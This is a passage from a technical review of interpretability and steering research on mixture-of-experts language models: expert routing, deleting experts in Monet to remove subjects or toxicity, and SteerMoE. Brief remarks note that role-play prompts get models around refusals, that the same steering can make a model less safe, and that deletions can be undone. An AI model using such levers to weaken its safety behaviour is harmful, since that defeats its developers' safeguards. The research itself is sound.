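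The researchers tested this in the middle layers of five MoE models by comparing all pairs of tokens in 16 passages of web text. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. This shows that similar hidden states are sufficient for similar routing. The paper's abstract also calls them necessary, which conflicts with the second result.

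The bound applies to scores, but a small change in scores can still change which experts are selected when two are nearly tied. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the hidden states and discarded the rest. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. An expert often ranked near the bottom of the selection may therefore be hard to describe, because small differences decide whether the router uses it.

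The researchers also took solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions by 60 language models, ran them through three MoE models, and listed the experts used most for each solution. Solutions to the same question by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, about the same as solutions to different questions by one model. Two solutions by the same model to the same question shared many more. Routing evidently depended on how a solution was written at least as much as on which problem it solved.

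### Experts and k-means clusters

If routing follows the hidden states, researchers might get the same groups of tokens without any experts. K-means is a standard method that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each to the nearest of several centres. The squared distance from a hidden state h to a centre c is

‖h − c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2c·h + ‖c‖²

The first term is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest value of c·h − ‖c‖²/2. This is a linear score plus a constant, and a router scores experts with the same kind of calculation. K-means and a router that picks one expert can therefore divide the space in the same way, although their boundaries come from different training objectives.

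One researcher who trained several MoE designs in search of interpretable experts found at first that k-means on the residual stream would also find anything the experts specialised in. The researcher said this informally and published no numbers. If this holds widely, experts add little to what people can learn about a model by clustering its activations.

It would matter less for control, because an expert has its own weights and adds its own output, while a cluster is only a way to sort tokens. A developer can change what the model computes by removing an expert, but a dense model has no part that corresponds to a cluster. If experts match concepts no better than clusters do, though, removing an expert won't cleanly remove any concept.

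The same researcher later concluded that the comparison was incomplete, because experts respond to more abstract functions and leave information such as the language of the text in the residual stream.

### Sequences of experts

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, provide evidence for this distinction. They split each hidden state into a visible part, which affects the router's scores, and an invisible part, which doesn't. In the earlier example with three numbers, the state (2, 1, 9) has the visible part (2, 1, 0) and the invisible part (0, 0, 9). The visible part has at most as many dimensions as there are experts. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer and hidden states with 2,048 dimensions, so at least 1,920 dimensions can't affect which experts the router selects in that layer.

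Across six MoE models, information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mainly in the invisible part, especially in the middle layers. The visible part predicted the top expert in the same layer with about 99% accuracy, as expected, since the router's scores depend only on that part. It predicted the next layer's top expert with about 35% accuracy, compared with 65–75% for the invisible part. Guessing among 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1–3% of the time, so 35% is well above chance, although Ye and colleagues describe it as almost no information. The invisible part also has far more dimensions to predict from. Still, the results suggest that routers in successive layers sort tokens by different properties.

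If each layer sorts tokens differently, the sequence of choices can be much more specific than any one of them. Picking one expert out of 32 sorts tokens into 32 groups, while nine such choices in a row allow 32⁹ combinations, or about 35 trillion. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert in nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, then grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages, and another contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. In Qwen3, colons followed visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

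They conclude that a path has a single meaning, even though individual experts have several. But there are 35 trillion possible paths, so any group of tokens that share a path will be narrow, and many tokens may be the only ones on their path. Coherent groups do exist, but this doesn't show that most of the model's processing falls into them.

In a further comparison relevant to the k-means objection, the researchers ran k-means with 32 clusters in each of the nine layers, separately on the visible part, the invisible part and the full hidden state. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer. For all three, an automatic judge found at least 95% of the groups interpretable. Samples of ten tokens per group contained on average 1.1 different tokens for the invisible part, 1.4 for the full state and 4.3 for the visible part. Groups from the full state thus mostly repeated one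 word, while groups from the visible part contained different words with a similar function.

Routers therefore seem to pick up something that ordinary clustering misses. Ye and colleagues also describe the groups from the visible part as more monosemantic, but that doesn't follow, because a group that contains only the word "sugar" also has one meaning. The groups from the visible part are instead more abstract.

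### What would happen if one expert were switched off

The four studies lead to different predictions about what happens when an expert is switched off. If Herbst and colleagues are right, switching off the expert for LaTeX brackets should make the model worse at closing them and do little else. Such control would be rather specialised, since their examples include no expert for flattery or dishonesty. If Lasy and colleagues are right, removing an expert to stop the model from talking about spices would also affect its C code. Testing the model only on recipes would miss that side effect.

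The geometric account predicts that removing an expert will do similar damage to texts with similar hidden states, which may include requests that people consider unrelated. Two answers to the same question may also be damaged by different amounts. On this view, a developer has to measure which texts use the expert, because a list of topics isn't enough to predict the side effects.

Those texts have to include the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues measured how often gpt-oss-20b used each expert on a single paragraph of text, then kept only the 12 most used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. The model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts, but rose substantially when the text included generated answers. Testing on prompts alone would have made the removed experts seem unimportant.

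If paths are the units with a single meaning, an expert is an even less natural thing to remove. In gpt-oss-20b, each expert lies on one in 32 of all possible paths through its layer, so switching it off interferes with a huge number of them. It also changes the residual stream, which can alter which experts later routers select. A path can't be deleted because it isn't a component of the model. A developer could use the path to detect a concept and intervene only when a token has followed most of it, but would need something else to control the concept. Ye and colleagues suggest changing the visible part to redirect the routing, but leave open what effects this would have downstream.

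Neurons might be a better choice than experts or paths of experts. Lasy and colleagues note that an expert can represent each of its features cleanly even when the router sends it a mixture of unrelated inputs, as in the toy models. Herbst and colleagues' findings on single neurons would then be compatible with experts that serve many purposes. The expert for compiler instructions and spices might have separate neurons for each, and a developer could switch off only the spice neurons. But this is an inference from probes, which measure how well neurons detect features, and none of the four studies compared the effects of removing a neuron, an expert and the experts along a path.

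Switching off an expert may also do almost nothing, whatever its label. Engmann and colleagues removed OLMoE's eight selected experts one after another, starting with the most heavily weighted, at 500 token positions per test. In the layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight raised the average prediction loss by less than 0.083, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by less than about 8%. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which lowers that probability by about 35%.

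Removing nearly any expert in an early layer looks harmless on average, so a harmless removal there is weak evidence that the label was right and the expert had no other role. An average over ordinary text can also hide a large effect on a few rare tokens. Engmann and colleagues found the late-layer effect in OLMoE but not in Qwen3, so developers can't assume that the last layers are always the best place to intervene.

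### Experts that act together

Experts that are regularly active together may have a joint function that no test of a single expert would reveal, as with the pair of features that encoded dogs, cats and birds.

Suppose expert A adds (5, 3) to the residual stream, expert B adds (−5, 3), and the router always selects both. Their effects on the first number cancel, so the total is (0, 6). A researcher who looks at A alone would label it by its larger effect, which is on the first number, although the pair never changes that number. If she switches A off, only B's (−5, 3) remains, so the layer now changes the first number, which it never does in the intact model.

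Experts can also duplicate each other, so that removing either has no effect but removing both does. A researcher can detect both cases by testing the pair as well as its members:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

An interaction of zero means the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects. With duplicates, each separate effect is zero, so the interaction is the whole combined effect.

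*Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026), a study of how to shrink MoE models, provides some evidence on how much experts overlap. It compared how often pairs of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are active together with how similar their weights are. The correlation was between 0.09 and 0.21 for the weights that help determine which inputs activate an expert's neurons, and close to zero for the expert's other weights. Experts that work together are therefore not near-copies in their weights. But comparing weights directly can miss similar functions, because reordering an expert's neurons changes its weight matrices without changing what it computes.

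*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examined six MoE models and found that experts eligible for the same token write their outputs in overlapping sets of directions. The experts the router selected fitted the token better than those it did not, but this advantage was smaller alongside the other experts selected for that token. Lower-ranked experts could still be useful, so they weren't simply redundant. These findings are consistent with several experts making related contributions, so that a label for one expert describes only part of what they do together.

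In at least one intervention, neighbouring experts showed no sign of sharing a function. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model with single-neuron experts, blocking the time expert and up to 99 of its neighbours lowered the probability of time words no more than blocking the time expert alone. But this is weak evidence, because the router may not have selected those neighbours on the test prompts.

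Testing every combination of experts is infeasible because each OLMoE layer can choose eight of its 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways. But each layer has only 2,016 pairs, and researchers could begin with those that are active together most often. This would still miss functions that need three or more experts, or experts in different layers.

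## Removing knowledge by deleting small experts

If one expert handles both compiler instructions and spices, a natural remedy is to use many more, much smaller experts. Monet does this with 262,144 experts in every layer. Park and colleagues deleted the experts associated with a school subject, a programming language or toxic text, then measured what the model could still do. The deletions mostly affected the intended abilities, but for most school subjects they removed only a small part of the model's ability.

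### PEER's single-neuron experts

Monet builds on an earlier design called PEER. Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, reduced each expert to one neuron:

E(x) = σ(u·x) v

The expert reads the residual stream along u, applies an activation function σ such as ReLU, and writes the result along v. A PEER layer has about a million of these experts (1,024 × 1,024), so a router would need too much compute to score them one by one.

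PEER gives each expert a key, a vector that the router compares with the input. Each key has two halves, each drawn from its own list of 1,024. The router finds the 16 highest-scoring halves in each list and scores only their 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. These must include the 16 best experts, because an expert whose first half ranked 17th or lower would score below at least 16 others with the same second half. Eight of these searches, called heads, run in parallel, so up to 128 experts process each token.

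PEER was designed for efficiency. With the same training compute, a model with one PEER layer reached a perplexity of 16.5 on web text, compared with 18.3 for a dense model and 17.1 for a model with 128 large experts. The experiments didn't test whether the experts had clear meanings or could be used for control.

PEER saves computation but needs a lot of memory, because every expert has its own u and v. A million experts and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers require about 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Park and colleagues calculate that using PEER throughout a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters. The original experiments avoided this by replacing only one layer with PEER, but that leaves most of the model's knowledge outside the experts.

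### Composing experts from halves

Monet also splits the experts themselves. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half, much as 512 first names and 512 surnames give 262,144 full names. In the "horizontal" version, the expert made from first half i and second half j is

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + aᵢ) + bⱼ

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Uᵢ reduces the residual stream to 16 numbers, and Vⱼ maps them back to a full-size vector. The offsets aᵢ and bⱼ are constants, and σ sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. The halves need about 34 million parameters per layer, whereas 262,144 separate experts of this size would need 17 billion.

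The router scores the two lists separately and multiplies the results:

gᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ

Suppose it selects first halves 1 and 2 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and second halves 3 and 4 with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The layer then uses four experts:

| | Second half 3 (0.7) | Second half 4 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First half 1 (0.6) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| First half 2 (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The layer's output is the sum of all gᵢⱼEᵢⱼ(x), which for one head equals

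y = sum over j of gⱼ [ Vⱼ ( sum over i of gᵢσ(Uᵢx + aᵢ) ) + bⱼ ]

This form takes less compute because the layer mixes the outputs of the first halves once and passes the mixture to the second halves. As a result, the model never computes any single expert by itself. The sum over experts has no reconstruction error, but the model stores and runs the halves rather than whole experts.

Monet adds together the outputs of several heads, eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. A second, "vertical" version divides the experts differently, so that each half supplies 8 of the 16 neurons and produces half of the output's numbers. The routing score is still a product.

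### Training the router to specialise

Park and colleagues add two terms to the usual prediction loss. The first is lowest when the router uses all the halves equally. It is the average of −log g, which is 0.69 for two halves with weights of 0.5 each and 1.20 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The second term rewards a confident choice for each token:

ambiguity = 1 − largest g

If four halves share the weight equally, the ambiguity is 0.75, and if one half gets 0.9, it is 0.1. The total loss is

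loss = prediction loss + λ(uniformity + ambiguity)

with λ = 0.001. At this setting, the average ambiguity was 0.497, compared with 0.611 without the extra terms. The top half in each list therefore received about half the weight, and the top expert in each head probably received only about a quarter. A larger λ of 0.005 lowered the ambiguity to 0.260 but also slightly lowered accuracy on standard tests. Park and colleagues didn't report whether it made the experts easier to delete cleanly.

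Neither term depends on what the experts represent. A router can choose experts with high confidence and still send two unrelated topics to the same one. The uniformity term may work against giving each expert a clear meaning, because some concepts are much more common than others. A LessWrong explainer of Monet makes this point about load balancing in general, noting that an expert for a common subject has to be used more often than one for a rare subject.

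### The cost compared with dense models

For comparison, Park and colleagues trained dense models of similar size on the same 100 billion tokens.

| Size of dense model | Dense | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 46.3 | 45.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| 3.8 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 50.3 |

*Average accuracy in per cent on eight tests, without examples in the prompt (Park and colleagues). The Monet models have slightly more parameters than the dense ones.*

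The vertical version lost 0.6 to 1 point and the horizontal version lost about 2. With five examples in the prompt, the largest models lost 1.7 and 3.2 points respectively. These losses are modest, especially compared with those from running Gemma 2 through SAEs at many layers. But they don't shrink as the models grow, and the largest model has only 4.1 billion parameters.

Monet also lacks the main advantage of ordinary MoE models, saving computation. It computes the first halves for every token and then sets most of their weights to zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needed about 8% more computation than the dense one, even though it reuses each routing decision for four consecutive layers.

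### Deleting school subjects

In the first deletion experiment, Park and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions into 14 subjects. An expert counted as a biology expert, for example, if its routing score on biology was at least twice its score on any other subject. Because layers share routing, the 24 layers have six sets of scores, about 1.57 million in total. About 32% of these met the rule for one of the subjects. The researchers then removed one subject's experts at a time.

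| Subject | Experts deleted | Before | After | Average change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.5 | 40.5 | 35.8 | −0.4 |
| Business | 1.5 | 47.5 | 42.9 | −0.1 |
| Chemistry | 1.9 | 29.6 | 24.1 | −0.3 |
| Computer science | 1.8 | 28.3 | 27.3 | −0.5 |
| Economics | 1.7 | 31.3 | 28.9 | −0.1 |
| Engineering | 1.5 | 33.8 | 29.7 | −0.1 |
| Health | 4.0 | 38.5 | 35.3 | 0.0 |
| History | 7.5 | 39.3 | 37.2 | −0.2 |
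| Law | 3.0 | 32.1 | 31.3 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Other | 0.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Philosophy | 1.7 | 37.9 | 36.4 | −0.2 |
| Physics | 1.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 | −0.3 |
| Psychology | 1.1 | 39.9 | 37.3 | −0.2 |

*Share of experts deleted and MMLU accuracy, both in per cent, for Monet with 1.4 billion parameters (calculated from Park and colleagues)*

The deletions were selective. On average, the target subject lost 2.7 points and the others lost 0.2. Of the 14 subjects, 13 lost more when their own experts were deleted than when any other subject's were. If the choice of experts made no difference, this would happen in about one subject. The exception was "Other", a mixture of leftover questions. Some of the side effects make sense, such as biology losing 2.4 points when the chemistry experts were deleted.

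But the same table is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. Guessing scores 25%, so the model had almost no measurable ability in mathematics to begin with. Its fall to 22.2% therefore can't be a loss of knowledge, and it shows that scores can move by 3 points for other reasons. The engineering test has only 145 questions, so the drop of 4.1 points is a difference of six correct answers.

Subjects where the model started well above chance are more informative. In the seven subjects where it began at least 10 points above guessing, it lost between 3% and 30% of that lead. It kept 80% of its lead in business, its best subject. Chemistry was the only subject where a real, though small, lead disappeared entirely. The model kept 70% of its lead in biology, so this result would be inadequate for a developer who wanted to remove dangerous biological knowledge.

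Park and colleagues also don't mention using separate questions to choose the experts and to test the effect of deleting them. If the same questions were used for both, some of the chosen experts may have responded to the wording of those questions, and deleting the experts would have a smaller effect on new questions about the subject.

### Whether the comparison with SAEs was fair

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models. In their own dense model, they suppressed the neurons most active on a subject. In OLMoE, no expert met the twofold rule, so they removed the experts that were most often the top choice. In Gemma 2 2B, they suppressed SAE features.

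| Model | Target subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense model | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma with SAEs, compared with Gemma alone | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma with SAEs, compared with SAEs inserted but nothing suppressed | −0.3 | −0.1 |

*Average change in accuracy in percentage points (calculated from Park and colleagues)*

The SAE losses are measured relative to Gemma without SAEs. The LessWrong explainer suggested that accumulated reconstruction errors might have caused these losses. A commenter who had tried unlearning with SAEs agreed, because he had seen a similar drop when he used reconstructed activations. The full results support this explanation. Inserting the SAEs without suppressing any features lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, so suppressing the features accounted for only about 0.3 of the 4.2 points lost in the target subject.

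The suppression itself therefore had almost no effect on any subject, so the problem was its weak effect on the target, not poor selectivity. It may have been too weak, since the biology feature that Farrell and colleagues tested changed the model's answer only when they clamped it to a negative value. Stronger suppression might have worked better, but it might also have caused more side effects.

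The dense model is the best comparison because it had the same training data and about the same size. Its performance dropped slightly less than Monet's on the target subjects, but about six times as much on other subjects. This is decent evidence that Monet's structure helps. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because the researchers suppressed about 6% of the dense model's neurons per subject and only about 2% of Monet's experts. Suppressing fewer neurons would have reduced the side effects, and probably the intended effect too. To isolate the effect of Monet's structure, researchers would have to vary the number suppressed in both models and compare the side effects at the same loss in the target subject.

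### Deleting programming languages

The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and used the same twofold rule to find experts for six languages. They measured performance with pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem passes its tests.

| Language | Experts deleted | Before | After | Average change in other languages |
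|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6 | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 4.1 | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 5.2 | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1 | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1 | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4 | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

*Share of experts deleted and pass@100, both in per cent (calculated from Park and colleagues)*

The target languages lost between 9.1 and 30.6 points. Unlike MMLU, this test gives no credit for guessing, so a score near zero means the ability has almost disappeared. Zero is also hard to reach with 100 attempts, because a model that solves a problem once in every 100 tries would still pass with a probability of 63%. The commenter on LessWrong found these results very strong compared with his own earlier attempt.

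In three published examples, the model no longer continued a Python function in Python. It instead wrote a shell script in one, something resembling a C program in another, and a copyright notice in the third. The benchmark poses largely the same problems in every language, and scores for other languages did not drop much, so the deletion seems to have removed the ability to write Python while preserving most of the model's problem-solving ability. These results don't show that the model could no longer read or explain Python, or that it couldn't quickly relearn the language.

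Languages may be easier to delete than school subjects because they differ on almost every line, so the router can easily separate them. Questions about law and history, by contrast, share most of their vocabulary. This explanation fits the geometric account, in which routing follows the hidden states.

The number of experts deleted did not reliably predict how much a language's score fell. JavaScript lost by far the most experts but kept 70% of its score, while Lua lost the fewest and its score fell almost to zero. Some side effects were also larger than average. For example, deleting the Java experts lowered the Python score by 5.3 points, about a sixth of its original value.

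The main weakness is that Park and colleagues didn't compare deleting experts with suppressing language-specific neurons in a dense code model or SAE features in any code model. Those methods might also remove a programming language well, in which case the result would be evidence about programming languages more than about Monet.

### Deleting toxic experts

For toxicity, Park and colleagues measured the correlation between each expert's routing score and the toxicity of the text, and deleted the experts whose correlation was above a chosen threshold. They then had the model continue about 1,200 difficult prompts 25 times each. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of a prompt's 25 ratings, averaged over the prompts.

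| Experts deleted | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 92.6 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.767 | 90.9 | 47.9 |
| 4.1 | 0.657 | 76.8 | 47.8 |
| 14.4 | 0.552 | 56.4 | 46.7 |

*Results on toxic prompts, in per cent except for the second column (Park and colleagues)*

Deleting 4.1% of the experts clearly reduced toxicity without lowering average accuracy. Deleting 14.4% reduced toxicity further but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. On a second set of prompts, ToxiGen, deleting 5.4% of the experts lowered the toxicity score from 0.642 to 0.504 and accuracy by half a point. Deleting 15% lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Adjusting the threshold gives crude control over the strength of the effect, which grows fairly smoothly as more experts are deleted. After the 4.1% deletion, the model still produced at least one toxic continuation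 for 77% of the toxic prompts.

All eight accuracy tests are multiple-choice, so they could also miss damage to the model's writing. In one example, the strongest deletion produced a harmless but rambling sentence that the classifier rated as very safe. Measuring the fluency of the continuations would show how often this happened. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of experts.

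Selecting experts by correlation can also pick some for the wrong reason. One of the four "toxic" experts that Park and colleagues show is labelled "Disease" and is active on words such as "diseases", "cancers" and "infections" in health advice. Its correlation with toxicity is 0.34, about the same as that of the expert for "idiot". Deleting it to make the model more polite might change what the model writes about illness, a change that would hardly affect the average over eight general tests.

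The share of experts above each threshold differs between the two sets of prompts, so the researchers apparently chose the experts separately for each set. Testing experts chosen with one set on the other set would be a stronger check, since a developer can't repeat the selection for every kind of prompt that users might write.

### Labels and counts

Monet stands for "mixture of monosemantic experts", and some of the published examples fit the name well. One expert is active on the names of American states, and another on "Bay" in "Bayesian" but apparently not in "Bay Area". However, as the LessWrong explainer points out, the paper doesn't measure how many experts have such clear meanings, so these examples could be typical or the best of 262,144 experts.

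Some of the examples don't fit their labels. The expert labelled "Bay Areas" is active on "Bay" in three of its ten listed passages and on "Water" in the other seven, as in "South Florida Water Management District". An expert labelled "Biology" is active on some text about endangered species, but also on tortoiseshell glasses, tortillas and "tortured souls", seemingly because of the letters "tort". If this expert was among those deleted to remove biology knowledge, the deletion would also affect text about Mexican food, and MMLU would be very unlikely to detect that.

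Park and colleagues also used the model to generate descriptions of its own experts. For an expert active on "cartilage", the descriptions included a thin protective membrane. The researchers acknowledge that they give only examples of such descriptions and that their rules for choosing experts are basic.

Other researchers have had mixed results with similar designs. In the chess experiments by Yang and colleagues, Monet's neurons matched the known concepts less well than those of an ordinary dense model. *Interpretable by Construction* reports that pools of tiny experts, in a design based on PEER and Monet, specialised in areas such as computer code and biomedical text without being assigned these subjects. Deleting a pool might therefore be a better way to remove a whole subject than deleting individual experts. But the post describes finding such correlations with topics as the easy part,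 and it does not yet show that an expert's function explains its effect on the output.

According to *Research Log*, PEER and Monet also have trouble with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Adding a small ordinary feed-forward network, shared by all layers, worked well as a fix. But that network is always active, so deleting experts cannot remove the knowledge it holds.

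### Why deleting is easier than steering

Park and colleagues tested only the removal of knowledge. Steering would also require turning an expert up by a chosen amount, and the shared halves make this difficult. In the earlier example, doubling the weight of first half 1 would raise the score of expert (1, 3) from 0.42 to 0.84, but it would also raise the score of expert (1, 4) from 0.18 to 0.36. Doubling the weight of second half 3 instead would also raise the score of expert (2, 3). In a full layer, every expert shares a half with 1,022 others.

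Deletion has the same problem. Removing only expert (1, 3) should leave the scores 0, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12, but no weights for the halves produce those scores. Expert (1, 3) has a score of zero only if first half 1 or second half 3 has a weight of zero, and either change also sets another expert's score to zero.

The researchers therefore cannot use the efficient calculation. One of them told the LessWrong explainer's writer that they multiply out the full table of scores, set the chosen ones to zero, and then compute all the experts. With eight heads, that means about 2.1 million scores per token for each set of routing scores, instead of about 8,000. He described the extra memory and computation as a current limitation.

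Because experts share halves, "deleting" expert (1, 3) also leaves its weights in the model, where other experts need them, and only blocks that combination. Anyone with access to the model could undo this by removing the block. Editing one half of an expert would also change the 511 others that share it, and editing both halves would change 1,022 others.

Adding an expert's direction to the residual stream, as with an SAE feature, doesn't solve the problem either, because an expert has more than one direction. A horizontal Monet expert writes along 16 directions in proportions that depend on the input, and it shares all 16 with every other expert that has the same second half. PEER's experts would be easier to change one at a time because they have separate weights, but storing those weights takes the extra memory that Monet was designed to avoid.

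The LessWrong explainer's discussion includes a proposal for a "top-1" version of Monet, in which each head selects only one half from each list. Each head would then use one expert, and a researcher could replace it with another without affecting any other combination. With several heads, the model could still use several experts per token.

Limiting each head to one expert (top-1 routing) would simplify the intervention but restrict the model. In an example from Park and colleagues' published code, between 11 and 102 experts were noticeably active on each token of a short phrase, while a top-1 model with eight heads could use at most eight. Swapping in a different expert would also remove the one selected for that token. With only one candidate per list, the usual routing formula always gives a weight of 1, so a researcher would have to add a separate multiplier to vary the steering strength.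 The proposal is to train such a model and test how well it can be steered, which would also show how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

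## Steering through the router

In an ordinary MoE model, unlike in Monet, a researcher can increase a single expert's contribution by raising its router score. The layer's output still comes from trained experts, whereas a vector added directly to the residual stream may be one that no part of the model would ever produce.

### Why the effect can jump

Suppose the three experts from the earlier example, with outputs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−5, 5), have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, and the router keeps the two with the highest scores. The usual formula gives experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so the layer adds (6.2, 3.8). Raising expert 3's score by 0.09 changes nothing, because it still ranks third. Raising it by 0.11 puts it ahead of expert 2, so its weight jumps from 0 to about 0.38 and the layer adds (4.3, 1.9) instead.

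Beyond that point, a higher score smoothly shifts weight from expert 1 to expert 3, until the layer adds little except (−5, 5). Steering through the router can't have a larger effect than this, because a weight can't exceed 1. Adding αd doesn't cause the jump and has no such limit.

The jump is smaller if the displaced expert had little weight, which is probably common for the lowest-ranked of the eight experts. Each token also has its own threshold, so an average over a long answer may look smooth even if there are jumps at individual tokens.

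The number of experts the router selects per token also limits how many a researcher can force on. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), which steers several recent MoE models, gives the limit as four per layer in gpt-oss-120b and eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some models also have shared experts, which are active on every token regardless of the router's scores.

### How SteerMoE finds and forces experts

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, developed a method called SteerMoE and tested it on six models and 11 benchmarks. One aim was to make models answer from a supplied document instead of from memory. The researchers took questions from a reading test and ran each one twice, with and without the passage that contains the answer. They then counted how often the router selected each expert on the words of the question:

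risk difference = share of tokens using the expert with the passage − share without it

If the router selects an expert for 30% of tokens with the passage and 12% without it, that expert's risk difference is 0.18. SteerMoE switches on the experts with the most positive risk differences, switches off those with the most negative, or does both.

For safety, the pairs consisted of a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a harmful answer. The researchers counted only the tokens in the reply.

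SteerMoE switches an expert on by setting the expert's score slightly above the highest in the layer, and off by setting it slightly below the lowest. Suppose a router keeps two experts, and the top two have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If SteerMoE switches on a third expert, that expert gets a value just above 0.4, displaces the second expert, and shares the weight about equally with the first. SteerMoE has no weaker setting for a single expert, so the strength of the intervention depends on how many experts the researcher changes.

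| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Document without the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Document with altered facts | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| CF-TriviaQA (altered facts) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| MQuAKE (altered facts) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| MCTest (ordinary reading questions) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

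*Accuracy in per cent before and after steering towards the document (Fayyaz and colleagues). MCTest is a control.*

Steering raised the average score on the first five benchmarks by about 11 points in Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b and by 3 points in OLMoE. Fayyaz and colleagues report the largest gain, 27 points, in one of the other three models. These are changes in the models' written answers, so SteerMoE passes the first test for this behaviour in at least two large models.

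The comparison is with unsteered models, so it mostly doesn't show whether a better prompt would have worked as well. The second benchmark is an exception. Its prompts already include an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the document lacks the answer, and steering still added 6 to 12 points. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) claims that a related method, Domain Steering Mixture of Experts, needs no training and outperforms supervised fine-tuning.

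The evidence on safety is more limited because most models had little room to improve. On direct harmful requests, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b already gave safe replies 98–100% of the time. Mixtral's rate of safe replies rose by 3 to 14 points, depending on the benchmark. On prompts that use a role-play story to get around refusals, Qwen3's rate rose from 7% to 27%, but most replies were still unsafe. The same kind of control can also make a model less safe.

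### The cost to other abilities

Fayyaz and colleagues found little damage in their control tests. MCTest scores fell by at most 1 point in the three models above. Steering towards safety left fluency ratings at 99% or 100% in the four models they show in detail. All the models also continued to answer 100 harmless requests that contained alarming verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?"

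SteerMoE looks much better than the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, but its tests were easier to pass. Its control tests don't cover mathematics or exam knowledge, and a fluency rating would probably have missed most of Phi-3 Mini's losses.

MCTest is also a weak control for steering towards a document, because all its questions are about a story it supplies. SteerMoE switches off the experts that the model uses more when it has no document, so any harm would most likely appear in questions that the model has to answer from memory, which MCTest doesn't include.

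The number of changed experts adds to this concern. To make models follow documents, Fayyaz and colleagues switched off 500 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts and 100 of Mixtral's 256. For safety, they only had to switch on 15 in Qwen3 and 20 in Mixtral. Switching off so many experts removes a sizeable part of the model, and it doesn't depend on any of them having a single meaning.

Switching experts on was riskier than switching them off. In Qwen3, fluency fell much sooner as the researchers forced more experts on. They explain that a forced expert runs on every token, including many where it isn't useful. When they switch an expert off, the router can still choose among the rest. Training also encourages the router to spread its choices, so another expert can often take over.

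### Number of experts, selection and weight

Fayyaz and colleagues varied the number of experts they switched off in Qwen3 and measured accuracy on MQuAKE:

| Experts switched off | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by risk difference | 81 | 86 | 93 | 97 | 97 |
| Chosen by log-odds ratio | 81 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 78 |

*Accuracy in per cent (Fayyaz and colleagues)*

When the researchers ranked experts by risk difference, the effect grew steadily and then levelled off, as the third test requires. The log-odds ratio ranks rarely used experts highly, because an increase from 1 use to 50 is a larger ratio than one from 10,000 to 50,000. Switching off 500 of those experts had almost no effect on accuracy. The gain therefore depended on which experts the researchers removed and wasn't a general result of disturbing the model.

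But a user has to find the right number. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend a search that considers both the target behaviour and fluency, and the best numbers differed widely between models. MQuAKE is one of the benchmarks they report results on, so searching on it could somewhat inflate the reported gain. SteerMoE used one setting for each model and task across all of that task's benchmarks, whereas feature steering usually requires a new search for every feature.

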